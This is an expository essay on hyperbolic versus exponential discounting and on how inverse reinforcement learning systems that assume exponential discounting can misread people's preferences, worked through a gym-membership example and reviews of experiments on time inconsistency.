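# Hyperbolic Discounting and the Misreading of Human Preferences by Systems That Assume Exponential Discounting

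## Learning preferences from behaviour, and two ways of discounting the future

People usually care more about a reward that comes soon than about the same reward later. Economists call this discounting and have two main mathematical models of it. Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each extra day of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, it loses value quickly over the first days and slowly after that. An exponential discounter who decides today what to do next month will still agree with the decision when next month comes, but a hyperbolic discounter may change their mind.

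The choice of discounting formula also matters in computer science, where some systems learn what people value from records of their behaviour. Designers of these systems have to assume how people weigh sooner rewards against later ones, and most assume exponential discounting. Many experiments suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic. If so, these systems interpret behaviour with the wrong formula and can infer preferences that people do not have.

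### Inferring a reward from what an agent does

The standard description of the problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. At each moment, an agent (a person, an animal or a program) is in one of several possible states and chooses one of several possible actions. The action takes it to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a car in their essay on the pitfalls of learning human values this way. The states are the car's possible positions and orientations, and the actions are the control signals a driver can send it.

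A reward function assigns a number to each action the agent can take in each situation, representing how much the agent values that action before any discounting. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation, or the probability that it takes each one.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The aim of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is to infer the reward function behind a policy or a record of actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) compare IRL to revealed preference, the practice in economics of inferring people's preferences from their choices.

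Inferring rewards from actions requires an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. This assumption is the behavioural model, a function that maps a reward function to a policy. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm inverts this function by searching for a reward function that the behavioural model would map to a given policy. The algorithm often uses Bayesian inference. It starts with a prior distribution over reward functions, calculates how likely the observed actions would be under each, and shifts probability towards the reward functions that make those actions likely.

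The simplest behavioural model is optimality, on which the agent always takes the best action available. It is too brittle for real data, since a single slip would rule out the agent's true reward function for good. Most researchers therefore allow for random error, and the usual way to do so is softmax noise, also called Boltzmann rationality. Write Q(s, a) for the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. The probability of each action is then proportional to an exponential of its value:

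P(a | s) ∝ exp(α · Q(s, a))

The number α sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the only alternative is worth 0. With α = 0 the agent chooses at random. With α = 1 it takes the better action about 73 per cent of the time, and with α = 5 about 99 per cent. The agent sometimes makes mistakes, but rarely ones that lose a lot of value. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists optimality and Boltzmann rationality among the three most common behavioural models. The third is causal entropy maximisation, in which the agent trades reward against keeping its actions varied.

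Even a perfect behavioural model leaves some ambiguity about an agent's preferences. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so that reward function is consistent with anything the agent might do. Different nonzero reward functions can also lead to identical behaviour. People can do the same thing for different reasons, and watching them for longer does not always reveal which reasons they have.

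### Why a good prediction can come with the wrong reward

IRL has uses that have little to do with human values. Biologists have used it to study animal behaviour, and engineers use it to train machines on tasks for which nobody can write down a good reward function by hand. That second difficulty is part of what drew the attention of people who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on what people want. If engineers cannot specify a reward function for a fairly narrow task without loopholes, they have little hope of specifying human values directly. Learning the values from behaviour looks like a way round the problem. Steinhardt and Evans name the computer scientist Stuart Russell as the most prominent advocate of the idea, and they point to a practical attraction as well. Ordinary supervised learning needs people to label examples for each task, whereas any record of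 human behaviour is a potential source for IRL, from the logs of a social network to history books. (They doubt that current methods can make much use of the history books.)

How much the accuracy of a learned reward function matters depends on what it is used for. In imitation learning, the goal is a machine that copies an expert. Skalse and Abate observe that it does no harm there if the inferred preferences differ from the expert's own, as long as they help with the copying. But when the aim is to find out what a person wants so that a system can act on it, the inferred reward function has to be right, or close to right, because the system will use it in situations where the person has never acted.

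A model can predict a person's actions very well and still be wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans give a simple example in which someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person loves boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the goal, and how the work leads to it, can improve on this by only one day in a hundred, and a small mistake in its account of the plan is enough to wipe out that advantage. Any method that selects models by their predictive accuracy may therefore select the one that assumes a love of boring tasks.

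Steinhardt and Evans raise the objection that real behaviour is richer than the list of days in their own example. A person working towards an exam studies differently from a person reading for pleasure, and a model that accounts for the exam should predict those details better. Steinhardt and Evans accept this point but reply that in language technology, models that treated a sentence as a plain sequence of words long outperformed models built on its grammatical structure, although linguists had good reason to expect the opposite. This precedent concerns text rather than people at work, so it does not show how often the problem will arise in preference learning, but it does make it unsafe to assume that the model with the truer mechanism will predict better.

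A second example is closer to discounting. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking almost perfectly and still fail to identify what the person values. Softmax noise does not help, because it treats departures from the best action as random errors, and random errors would not consistently favour smoking. Evans and his co-authors warn that a learner that treats a systematic bias as random error may conclude that the person never preferred the other option.

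The inferred reward function depends on the behavioural model, and the standard models are crude. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how human preferences lead to human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Nobody has such an account, so every behavioural model in use is misspecified, meaning that it differs from the process that produced the behaviour. Researchers therefore need to know which errors in the model seriously damage the inferred reward function and which are harmless. The discounting assumption is a natural place to look, because it affects every choice whose consequences arrive at different times.

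### Three discount functions

A discount function, written d(t), gives the weight that an agent attaches now to a reward that will arrive after a delay of t. By convention d(0) = 1, so an immediate reward counts in full. To value a plan, the agent multiplies each reward in it by the weight for its delay and adds up the results:

Value = d(0)·r₀ + d(1)·r₁ + d(2)·r₂ + …

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) traces this model of discounted utility to the economist Paul Samuelson, who introduced it in 1937. Economists and computer scientists still use it widely, and most of the argument since then has been about the shape of d.

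The exponential function is d(t) = γ^t, for some number γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, each day of delay reduces a reward's weight to nine tenths of what it was the day before. There are respectable arguments for this form. Lattimore and Hutter mention that it describes an agent who has a fixed chance, 1 − γ, of dying at each step and who does not care about anything after death. It also matches a fixed rate of interest. It is convenient too, because the weights add up to a finite total, so even an endless stream of rewards has a finite value.

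The hyperbolic function is d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1 and t in days, a reward loses half its weight over the first day, but only 1/32 of its remaining weight between day 30 and day 31. Over an unlimited future, these weights add up to an infinite total, so theorists who work with hyperbolic agents often restrict themselves to problems that are certain to end after some number of steps. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) makes this restriction for most of its results.

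Economists often prefer a third form, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which is easier to handle. It sets d(0) = 1 and d(t) = βδ^t for every later t. Here δ works like γ in the exponential function, and β, a number below 1, reduces the value of everything that is not immediate by the same extra proportion. In *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2010), the economist David Laibson, who did much to establish the model, illustrates it with a discount of about 50 per cent between the present period and the one after it, and about 5 per cent between one future period and the next. The table applies the three formulas to delays in days and uses Laibson's rates for the third.

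| Discount function | Weight after 1 day | After 2 days | After 10 days | After 30 days | Share of weight kept from day 30 to day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 97% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, δ = 0.95, βδ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 95% |

The first and last columns show the important difference between the agents. For an exponential agent, a reward keeps 90 per cent of its value over any one-day delay, near or far. The hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic agents are very impatient when choosing between today and tomorrow, but quite patient when choosing between day 30 and day 31.

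That combination produces preference reversals. Evans and colleagues use a standard case in which a person can have 100 dollars today or 110 dollars tomorrow, and discounts with d(t) = 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay in days. The 100 dollars keep their full value and the 110 dollars are discounted to 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the 100.

If both payments are moved a month into the future, the choice is between 100 dollars on day 30 and 110 dollars on day 31. The first is worth 100/31, or about 3.23, and the second 110/32, or about 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the 110. When day 30 arrives, the original calculation applies again and the same person takes the 100, even though they have learned nothing new and only the date has changed.

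With this discount function, the person values the two payments equally when the smaller is nine days away, since 100/10 and 110/11 both equal 10. If it is further away, the person plans to wait for the larger sum, and if it is closer, the person plans to take the smaller one. With Laibson's quasi-hyperbolic numbers, the person plans to wait and switches only on the day the smaller payment is due. An exponential agent never switches. It compares 100γ^t with 110γ^(t+1), and because γ^t cancels, its choice depends only on whether 1.1γ is greater than 1, however far away the payments are.

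A k of 1 per day is unrealistically high for money. Few people would treat 110 dollars tomorrow as equal to 55 today, and a person with k below 0.1 would wait for the 110 dollars in both cases. The example uses a large k only to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Any k above zero produces the same reversal for some pair of payments with a smaller premium for waiting.

### Why only exponential discounting keeps plans stable

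The reversal is a case of time inconsistency, in which an agent prefers one plan beforehand and another when the moment comes, despite having learned nothing new. Every discount curve that is steeper at first allows such reversals, not just the hyperbola. The economist Strotz (1955) proved in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that if an agent counts delay from the present moment, only a constant discount rate, which means exponential discounting, guarantees that the agent will keep endorsing its own plans.

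In Strotz's example, a man decides in 1956 how to divide his spending between 1957 and 1958. He will confirm the decision in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years is the same to him as it was in 1956. The two years are one and two years away in 1956, but zero and one year away in 1957. So the weight he gives to a year must fall by the same proportion when the delay goes from zero to one year as when it goes from one to two. The same reasoning applies to any pair of neighbouring years.

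Lattimore and Hutter give a version of the argument for discrete time. Take two dates one step apart, and choose a reward for each so that the agent is indifferent between them when both dates are far off. If the relative weight of the two dates shifts as they approach, the agent comes to prefer one reward, and a slight adjustment of the rewards then produces a full reversal of preference. Such reversals are impossible only if the ratio d(t+1)/d(t) has the same value, γ, for every t. Since d(0) = 1, it follows that d(1) = γ, d(2) = γ², and in general d(t) = γ^t.

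The condition that the agent counts delay from the present is essential. Strotz notes that he might give special weight to a glass of champagne on 26 September either because the date is a certain distance away or because it is his birthday. The second reason does not change as the date approaches, so weights attached to calendar dates cause no inconsistency. Lattimore and Hutter prove more generally that an agent is time-consistent exactly when the relative weights it gives to future dates stay fixed as it ages, whatever those weights are. For example, an agent that cares equally about everything up to some fixed date, and about nothing after it, is time-consistent even though its weights are far from exponential.

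An agent that always looks exactly two steps ahead fails the test, and Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which such an agent never collects any reward. It can collect a reward at any step, and the reward grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. Because the agent counts only what it can get now or at the next step, it always judges that waiting one more step is better, so it waits forever. Lattimore and Hutter chose this case for its severity, and they concede that the many game-playing programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead rarely seem to have this kind of problem.

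### One discount function, three agents

The discount function determines which plan an agent prefers at each moment. When its preferences at different moments conflict, what the agent does also depends on whether it foresees the conflict and whether it can stick to a plan it no longer likes. Skalse and Abate show this with an example about a gym.

The agent starts outside the gym, where it can buy a membership or go home. Buying has a utility of −1. Once the agent has a membership, it can exercise or go home. Exercising has a utility of −16, followed by a utility of 30 at the next step. Going home has a utility of 0 and ends the episode. The agent discounts hyperbolically with d(t) = 1/(1 + t), where t now counts steps.

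At the start, the cost of buying is immediate, the exercise is one step away and the benefit is two steps away. The plan to buy a membership and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is more than going home at once (0) or buying a membership without using it (−1).

After the purchase, the exercise is immediate and the benefit is one step away. Exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so the agent would rather go home. The weight on the effort has doubled from 1/2 to 1, while the weight on the benefit has risen only from 1/3 to 1/2.

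Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent that share this reward function and this discount function but deal with the conflict differently.

| Agent | Outside the gym | With a membership | Value, judged from the start, of what the agent actually does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys | Exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Buys | Goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | Would go home | 0 |

A resolute agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start, even when its later preferences differ. It buys the membership and exercises. The definition assumes this commitment without explaining where it comes from. A resolute agent may also need to keep track of time, because the right action in a given state can depend on how many steps have passed since it made the plan.

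A naive agent makes the best plan it can at every moment and wrongly expects its later selves to follow that plan. Outside the gym, it buys a membership because it expects to exercise. Once inside, it makes a new plan and goes home. This is the worst of the three results by the agent's original preferences, because it pays for a membership it doesn't use.

A sophisticated agent correctly predicts its later choices and plans around them. It foresees that it would not exercise if it had a membership. Buying a membership it will waste is worth −1 and going home is worth 0, so it goes home and never buys one.

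In the model of Evans and colleagues, naive and sophisticated agents both evaluate an action by simulating what they will do afterwards. In the program that implements the model, they differ only in the delay that the simulation passes to the future self. The naive agent simulates a future self that still discounts rewards by their distance from today. From outside the gym, exercising is then worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, so the agent expects to go through with it. The sophisticated agent simulates a future self that measures delays from the moment it acts. It expects that self to value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and to leave.

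Strotz described two strategies for a person who knows that he will not keep to his plans. One is consistent planning, in which he chooses the best plan among those he will really follow, as the sophisticated agent does when it goes home. The other is precommitment, in which he restricts his later choices or attaches a penalty to the wrong one. Suppose the gym offered a contract that fined members 2 for failing to exercise. Once it had a membership, the agent would compare −1 for exercising with −2 for going home, and it would exercise. From outside, the whole plan would again be worth 1, so the sophisticated agent would sign. It would even pay extra for the contract, as long as the price was below 1. A naive agent would see no reason to pay, since it already expects to exercise. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, by Laibson, builds a theory of saving on this motive, in which people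 hold some assets partly because they are hard to sell. Strotz reports that he took his own salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner.

Sophistication can reduce the harm done by present bias or increase it, depending on the task, so the three agents have no fixed ranking. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) shows this for people who must do something exactly once and who give extra weight to the present. If the activity is immediately unpleasant, naive people put it off, and awareness of the problem reduces the delay. If it is immediately rewarding, naive people do it too soon, and awareness makes them do it even sooner, because a person who expects to give in to temptation tomorrow has less reason to hold out today. Two people with the same tastes and the same discount function can therefore behave quite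 differently, with the naive one tending to act later in both kinds of task.

None of these complications arises for an exponential agent. Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting the resolute, naive and sophisticated policies coincide, and that all three are optimal. The gym example shows why. At the start, the plan to buy a membership and exercise is worth −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ), where the part in brackets is the value of exercising once the agent has a membership. The plan is worth more than going home only if that part is positive, so an agent that buys a membership will also use it. The agent buys and exercises if γ is above about 0.59, and goes home at once if it is below.

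An IRL system that assumes exponential discounting therefore doesn't need to distinguish between naive, sophisticated and resolute people, and its designers may never notice the distinction. But whatever the value of γ, an exponential agent with these rewards would buy a membership and then go home only by random error. When a naive hyperbolic agent buys a membership and then goes home, the system has to treat the behaviour as noise or infer different rewards.

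## Whether people really discount hyperbolically

An exponential learner misreads people in this way only if they resemble the hyperbolic agent at the gym. Two kinds of evidence suggest that they do, and researchers often merge them. In some experiments, people say on a single day how they value rewards at different delays, and their impatience per day falls as the delays get longer. In others, the experimenter asks again later about the same dates and finds that people have changed their minds. The results need not agree, because someone can have a hyperbolic discount curve on any given day and never abandon a plan, while people whose curves look exponential sometimes abandon theirs.

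### Curves measured on a single day

Collins's *Exponential discounting anomalies* describes a well-known 1981 experiment in which the economist Richard Thaler told people they could have a prize of 15 dollars today and asked how large a later prize would have to be to be equally attractive. The median answers were 30 dollars for a wait of three months, 60 dollars for a year and 100 dollars for three years.

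An exponential discounter who wants 30 dollars in three months instead of 15 now should want the sum doubled again every three months, to 240 dollars after one year and more than 61,000 after three. Thaler's subjects asked for only about 60 and 100 dollars. Their answers for the three delays imply continuously compounded yearly discount rates of about 277, 139 and 63 per cent. A hyperbola fits much better, but not exactly. The same answers imply a discount parameter k of 4, 3 and 1.9 per year, so a hyperbola fitted to the shortest delay overstates the subjects' impatience at the longest.

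Many later experiments gave the same general result. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, list a series of studies in which a hyperbolic function describes human choices better than an exponential one. Psychologists also found that pigeons discount hyperbolically, and James Mazur's 1987 work is a standard reference. The economist Ariel Rubinstein, in *"Economics and Psychology"?*, calls the link between pigeons and people tenuous, because an animal probably does not understand its choice as a person does. The case for hyperbolic discounting in humans therefore depends mainly on experiments on people.

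Most of those experiments used money, which is awkward because a discount function applies to when someone enjoys a reward or bears a cost, and a person who receives 100 dollars today need not spend it today. Someone who can borrow and save freely should take whichever payment is worth more at the market rate of interest, so their choices would reflect that rate rather than their impatience. People may also doubt that a later payment will arrive, or expect trouble collecting it. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) reports that several studies with careful controls for these problems found almost no time inconsistency over money on average.

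### Planning work and then doing it

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger avoided this difficulty by asking people to schedule work, which they can't borrow or save as they can money. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks of tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurry strings of Greek letters. In the first week, each person divided tasks between week 2 and week 3 at varying exchange rates, so postponing one task could mean doing more or less than one task later. In week 2, with the work now due, they made the same decisions again without seeing their earlier answers. The experimenters then randomly picked one of each person's decisions from the two weeks and held them to it. Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7 regardless of how they had scheduled the work, so the payment's timing could not affect their choices.

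The 80 people whose data Augenblick and colleagues analysed planned about 9 per cent more work for week 2 when they chose a week in advance than when they chose on the day. This is present bias, the extra weight on the present that β measures in the quasi-hyperbolic formula. Most of the same people also divided sums of money between dates. Their estimated β for money was 0.974, or 0.988 using only three-week delays. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 1, which would mean no present bias. By comparison, Laibson's illustrative numbers imply a β of about 0.53.

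Before the second round of work, the experiment also offered people a commitment device, which raised the probability that their advance plan would count from 0.1 to 0.9. When it was free, 59 per cent took it, mostly people who had shown present bias in the first round. This makes it less likely that their changes of plan were careless answers and suggests that some of them foresaw the problem. But they were not willing to pay for the commitment.

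The size of the effect is uncertain. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, objects that people made the advance decisions in a laboratory and the later ones online, so the setting changed along with the date. He adds that in a replication that gave early and late decisions equal odds of counting, the difference was significant only at high interest rates. Such experiments may also understate present bias. In a study of workers dividing 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, Reddinger (2025) found far greater present bias when a decision was certain to take effect. Most experiments carry out only one randomly chosen decision out of many, and people may be less tempted to avoid a small chance of having to work tonight than the certainty of it.

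### Steep curves and broken plans

The usual experiment on money asks people on a single day to choose between payments on a near pair of dates and on a distant pair. If they are more patient about the distant pair, researchers often conclude that they will reverse their choice when those dates come near. The researchers have not observed this reversal, and predicting it assumes that people will discount then exactly as they do today.

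Halevy tested the assumption on first-year economics students in Vancouver. He asked each student for three amounts:

- **Today's answer:** how much next week would be as good as 100 dollars now?
- **The advance answer:** how much in five weeks would be as good as 100 dollars in four weeks?
- **The later answer:** four weeks on, how much next week would be as good as 100 dollars now?

If today's answer equals the advance answer, the student's preferences are stationary: they depend on the gap between the payments, not on how far off both are. If the advance answer equals the later answer, the student is time-consistent. If today's answer equals the later answer, the student's preferences are time-invariant, meaning the student treats a given delay the same way whenever they face it. Any two of these properties imply the third. So a curve measured on one day predicts reversals only for people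 whose preferences are time-invariant.

Halevy ran the experiment twice, with a wait of four weeks the first time and five weeks the second. The table sorts the students by which of their answers agreed.

| Pattern of answers | Impatience varies with delay on the first day | Plan changes later | First experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | No | No | 41 | 22 |
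| Only the advance answer differs | Yes | Yes | 12 | 6 |
| Only the later answer differs | No | Yes | 25 | 12 |
| Only today's answer differs | Yes | No | 15 | 3 |
| All three differ | Yes | Yes | 24 | 16 |

A hyperbolic agent with a fixed discount function would give an advance answer lower than the other two, which puts it in the second row. Only 3 of the 117 students in the first experiment and 5 of the 59 in the second fitted that description.

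Discount curves measured on a single day were a poor guide to who would change their plans. In the first experiment, 61 students changed their plans, and 25 of them had given first-day answers that did not vary with delay. Of the 51 students whose first-day answers did vary with delay, 15 kept to their plans. Of the 61 who changed, 37 became less patient, a share that Halevy could not distinguish statistically from half.

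Some of these changes may have happened because students were short of cash, as Halevy suggests. In the first experiment, 25 students preferred 100 dollars now to even 110 dollars next week on at least one of the two occasions, including 18 of the 37 who became less patient. A student who plans to wait but then takes the money early because the rent is due is responding to a change in circumstances, which is not time inconsistency. An observer who sees only the two choices cannot tell whether the student's circumstances changed or the student was time-inconsistent.

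These findings all concern money, and Augenblick and colleagues also found little inconsistency in choices about money, so they are weak evidence that people keep to their plans about work, exercise or smoking. They are much stronger evidence that a hyperbolic curve does not prove that a person's preferences will reverse.

### An unknown risk of losing the reward

People who discount because of risk might have a hyperbolic discount curve and still keep their plans. Suppose a promised reward has a constant chance λ per day of disappearing, called the hazard rate. The reward is still there after t days with probability e^(−λt), so an agent that knows λ should discount exponentially. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998), Sozou considered an agent that does not know λ.

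Such an agent has to average over the values that λ might have. Suppose that its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low risks seem likelier than high ones. The probability density of λ is then (1/k)e^(−λ/k), and the weight on a reward at delay t is

d(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) · 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic function. The curve is steep at first because the risk may be high. It flattens because a reward that lasts a long time probably has a low risk, so another day's delay reduces its value only a little.

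The agent also learns as it waits. If the reward is still there after s days, high values of λ have become less plausible. Bayes' rule multiplies the density by e^(−λs), which gives another exponential distribution with the smaller mean k/(1 + ks). The weight on a reward a further t days away is now

1 / (1 + kt/(1 + ks)) = (1 + ks) / (1 + k(s + t)) = d(s + t) / d(s)

After waiting, the agent divides the weight of every remaining date by the same number, d(s), so it ranks those dates as it did at the start. In the earlier choice between 100 dollars on day 30 and 110 dollars on day 31, with k = 1 per day, the hyperbolic agent planned to wait but took the 100 dollars when day 30 came. Sozou's agent also plans to wait, and does. By day 30 it has seen the offer survive for 30 days, so its estimate of the daily risk has fallen from 1 to 1/31, and it values the 110 dollars at 110 × 31/32, or about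 106.6 dollars.

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, conclude that Sozou's model cannot explain why someone plans to do a tax return on 1 April and then puts it off to 15 April. They also say the model predicts the opposite, since the lower estimate of risk should make the person more patient. The formula supports only the first claim. On day 30 the agent will be more patient about a new choice between today and tomorrow than it was on day 0, but its ranking of two dates already in its plan does not change.

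Sozou's agent belongs with the people in Halevy's table for whom only today's answer differs. The first experiment had 15 such people, and about half were more patient about the distant dates, as Sozou's model requires. Halevy suggests that such students may not have trusted the experimenter until the experiment had run for a few weeks. Takahashi and colleagues found more direct support for the model in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, by asking people how likely they thought they were to receive delayed rewards. Story and colleagues report that these estimates fell hyperbolically with delay, and that people whose estimates fell faster also discounted more steeply.

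If this explanation is right, a learner should model the hyperbolic curve as the result of a person's belief that rewards may disappear, and should let that belief change with evidence. A learner that treats the curve as a fixed discount function will predict preference reversals that never happen, and will fail to predict that people become more patient when they have good reason to trust a promise.

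An actual reversal can also come from a belief. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, though either fruit might ripen early. At first the bird watches the blackberries, partly in the hope of an early harvest. As days pass without one, that hope fades, which lowers the expected value of the blackberries more than that of the raspberries. The bird may then do best to switch to the raspberries. It has a good reason to do so, because the absence of ripe fruit is new information. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that evolution could have turned this policy into an urge, which misleads animals and people when the timing of rewards differs from that in the situations where the urge evolved. The reversal counts as time inconsistency only in those cases.

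### The difficulty of valuing a delayed payment

Even a person with exponential preferences would have to work out what 50 dollars in twelve months is worth to them today, which is hard to do in one's head. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) argues that this difficulty produces most of the hyperbolic pattern in choices over money.

Enke and colleagues' main test kept the arithmetic of discounting but removed the delay. Participants valued payments such as 50 dollars "shrunk" twelve times, by 4 per cent each time, which the experimenters would pay at once. The correct value is a little under 31 dollars, however impatient the participant. Participants undervalued payments shrunk a few times and overvalued those shrunk many times. When the researchers treated each round of shrinking as a month's delay, apparent impatience declined with delay 86 per cent as strongly as in ordinary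 questions about waiting. The standard method of estimating β from the shape of the curve gave 0.85, which economists would normally read as clear present bias, even though every payment was immediate.

Participants who made larger errors in one task tended to give similar answers in the other, with a correlation of 0.34 between matching questions across 500 people. In a separate experiment, participants said how sure they were of their valuations and answered some questions twice. When they were certain and gave the same answer both times, the decline in impatience was a tenth as strong as in the other decisions. Enke and colleagues infer that valuation errors cause at least 90 per cent of the decline. That figure depends partly on comparing confident and unconfident decisions, which may differ in other ways. The questions about delay in both experiments were also hypothetical. But Enke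 and colleagues found the same link with uncertainty when they paid people in real food-delivery vouchers, and writing amounts or dates as arithmetic problems made choices more hyperbolic.

*Complexity and Time* gives much less reason to doubt the reversals. Enke and colleagues find that complexity does not distort estimates of present bias when the experimenter delays both payments by the same amount, because the gap people evaluate stays the same. The Berkeley workers likewise compared the same two weeks on both occasions, so difficult arithmetic does not explain why they planned more work than they later chose to do. But in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber found hyperbolic patterns even in choices where neither payment was immediate. Trouble with valuing long gaps can explain those patterns, but a special weight on the present cannot.

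For a learner, this would make the hyperbola a kind of noise that varies with delay. Softmax noise is the wrong model because the error is systematic and lies in how people value the options. People respond too little to differences in delay, so they treat the near future as too distant and the far future as too close. A learner that ignores this will mistake part of a calculation error for a preference. Some people seem aware of the problem. Enke and Graeber report that those who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

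### What a learner can reasonably assume

A learner can assume that people's impatience per day usually falls as delays grow, at least over short periods, but it has less reason to assume one particular formula. Collins reports that, across studies, the discount factor rises with the length of the delay, but that this relationship disappears if one excludes studies with horizons of a year or less. The evidence for a hyperbola is therefore much better for weeks and months than for decades. Pooling different people's data can also produce a hyperbola that describes none of them. The integral in Sozou's model works equally well if λ is each person's own fixed discount rate and the average is taken over a population, so a group of exponential discounters can have an exactly hyperbolic average.

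The strength of present bias depends on what people are choosing. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates from 28 articles that used the same method as the Berkeley study, in which people divide a budget between two dates. On average people were present-biased, but the estimates varied widely, mainly with whether the reward was money. This mattered less after Imai and colleagues corrected for a modest tendency to over-report present bias. A β estimated from cash payments may therefore not predict how someone will behave at the gym very well, and a learner would do better to estimate β separately for each kind of reward.

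People also differ a great deal. In the studies that Halevy collects, the share of people whose impatience declines with delay ranges from 17 to 54 per cent. The differences are partly stable. Story and colleagues note that a person's measured discounting changes little on retesting under similar conditions and is correlated across kinds of reward, and that smokers and people in credit card debt tend to discount more steeply. It therefore makes sense to give each person their own discounting parameters, with a prior wide enough to include people whose discounting is close to exponential.

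To tell whether a particular person's hyperbolic discounting reflects a bias, a belief or an error in valuation, a learner needs to see them choose between the same two dates on more than one day, and to know what they found out in between. Data from a single day isn't enough, however much there is.

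## How an exponential learner misreads a hyperbolic agent

Suppose a learner that assumes exponential discounting observes a person who discounts hyperbolically, with a curve that stays the same from day to day. Eventually the person will do something that no exponential agent with the same rewards would do. The learner cannot revise its assumption about the shape of the discount curve, so it has to explain the behaviour by changing something else in its model.

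### Reward, discount rate or noise

An IRL system can usually adjust up to three things: the reward function, the discount rate γ, and the amount of softmax noise. Which of these it misestimates depends largely on which ones the designers fixed in advance.

If the learner's designers fixed the discount factor γ and assumed little noise, the learner can fit a person's choices only by adjusting the reward function. A person who keeps skipping the gym then appears not to care much about fitness.

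If γ is free, the learner can keep the right rewards and instead infer that the person is extremely impatient. In an exercise from an economics course on MIT OpenCourseWare, Paul is indifferent between 10 dollars now and 11 dollars tomorrow. An observer who assumes he discounts exponentially must conclude that each day of delay reduces a reward to 10/11 of its value, which compounds to a factor of about 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ over a year. A million dollars in a year would then be worth less to Paul than a billionth of a dollar today. If the observer instead assumes quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.91, the same indifference implies a yearly factor of about 0.69.

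The third option is to treat the behaviour as random error. This can account for almost any choice, but it can't show in which direction the agent erred. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah et al., 2019) discusses a graduate student who loses sleep working towards a deadline and then misses it. People tend to underestimate how long a task will take, so the natural reading is that the student meant to finish earlier. A learner that assumes only random error has no reason to prefer this to the opposite reading, that the student overestimated the time needed and wanted to finish even later. Present bias raises the same difficulty because it also pushes choices in a consistent direction.

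All three adjustments have counterparts in real IRL methods. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier methods, some of which explain people's departures from ideal planning through the discount rate and others through noise or bias in the choice rule. A learner can choose among these adjustments because many combinations of a reward function and a planning process produce the same behaviour.

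### The gym, as an exponential learner sees it

The gym example shows where the learner's error appears for each kind of agent. A membership costs 1, exercise costs 16 and brings a benefit of 30 one step later, and the agent discounts with d(t) = 1/(1 + t). Suppose a learner is given the two costs, fixes γ at 0.9, and must infer the benefit b from the agent's policy.

Under the learner's exponential model, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9b to an agent that already has a membership. So b must be at least 16/0.9, or about 17.8, if the agent exercises, and at most that if it goes home. Buying a membership makes sense only if −1 + 0.9(−16 + 0.9b) is at least zero, which requires b to be at least 19.0.

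| Agent | Policy | Inferred benefit (true value 30) | What the learner cannot explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys, then goes home | At most 17.8 | The purchase |
| Sophisticated | Goes home, and would do so with a membership too | At most 17.8 | Nothing |
| Resolute | Buys, then exercises | At least 19.0 | Nothing |

The resolute agent is the only one of the three that the learner reads correctly.

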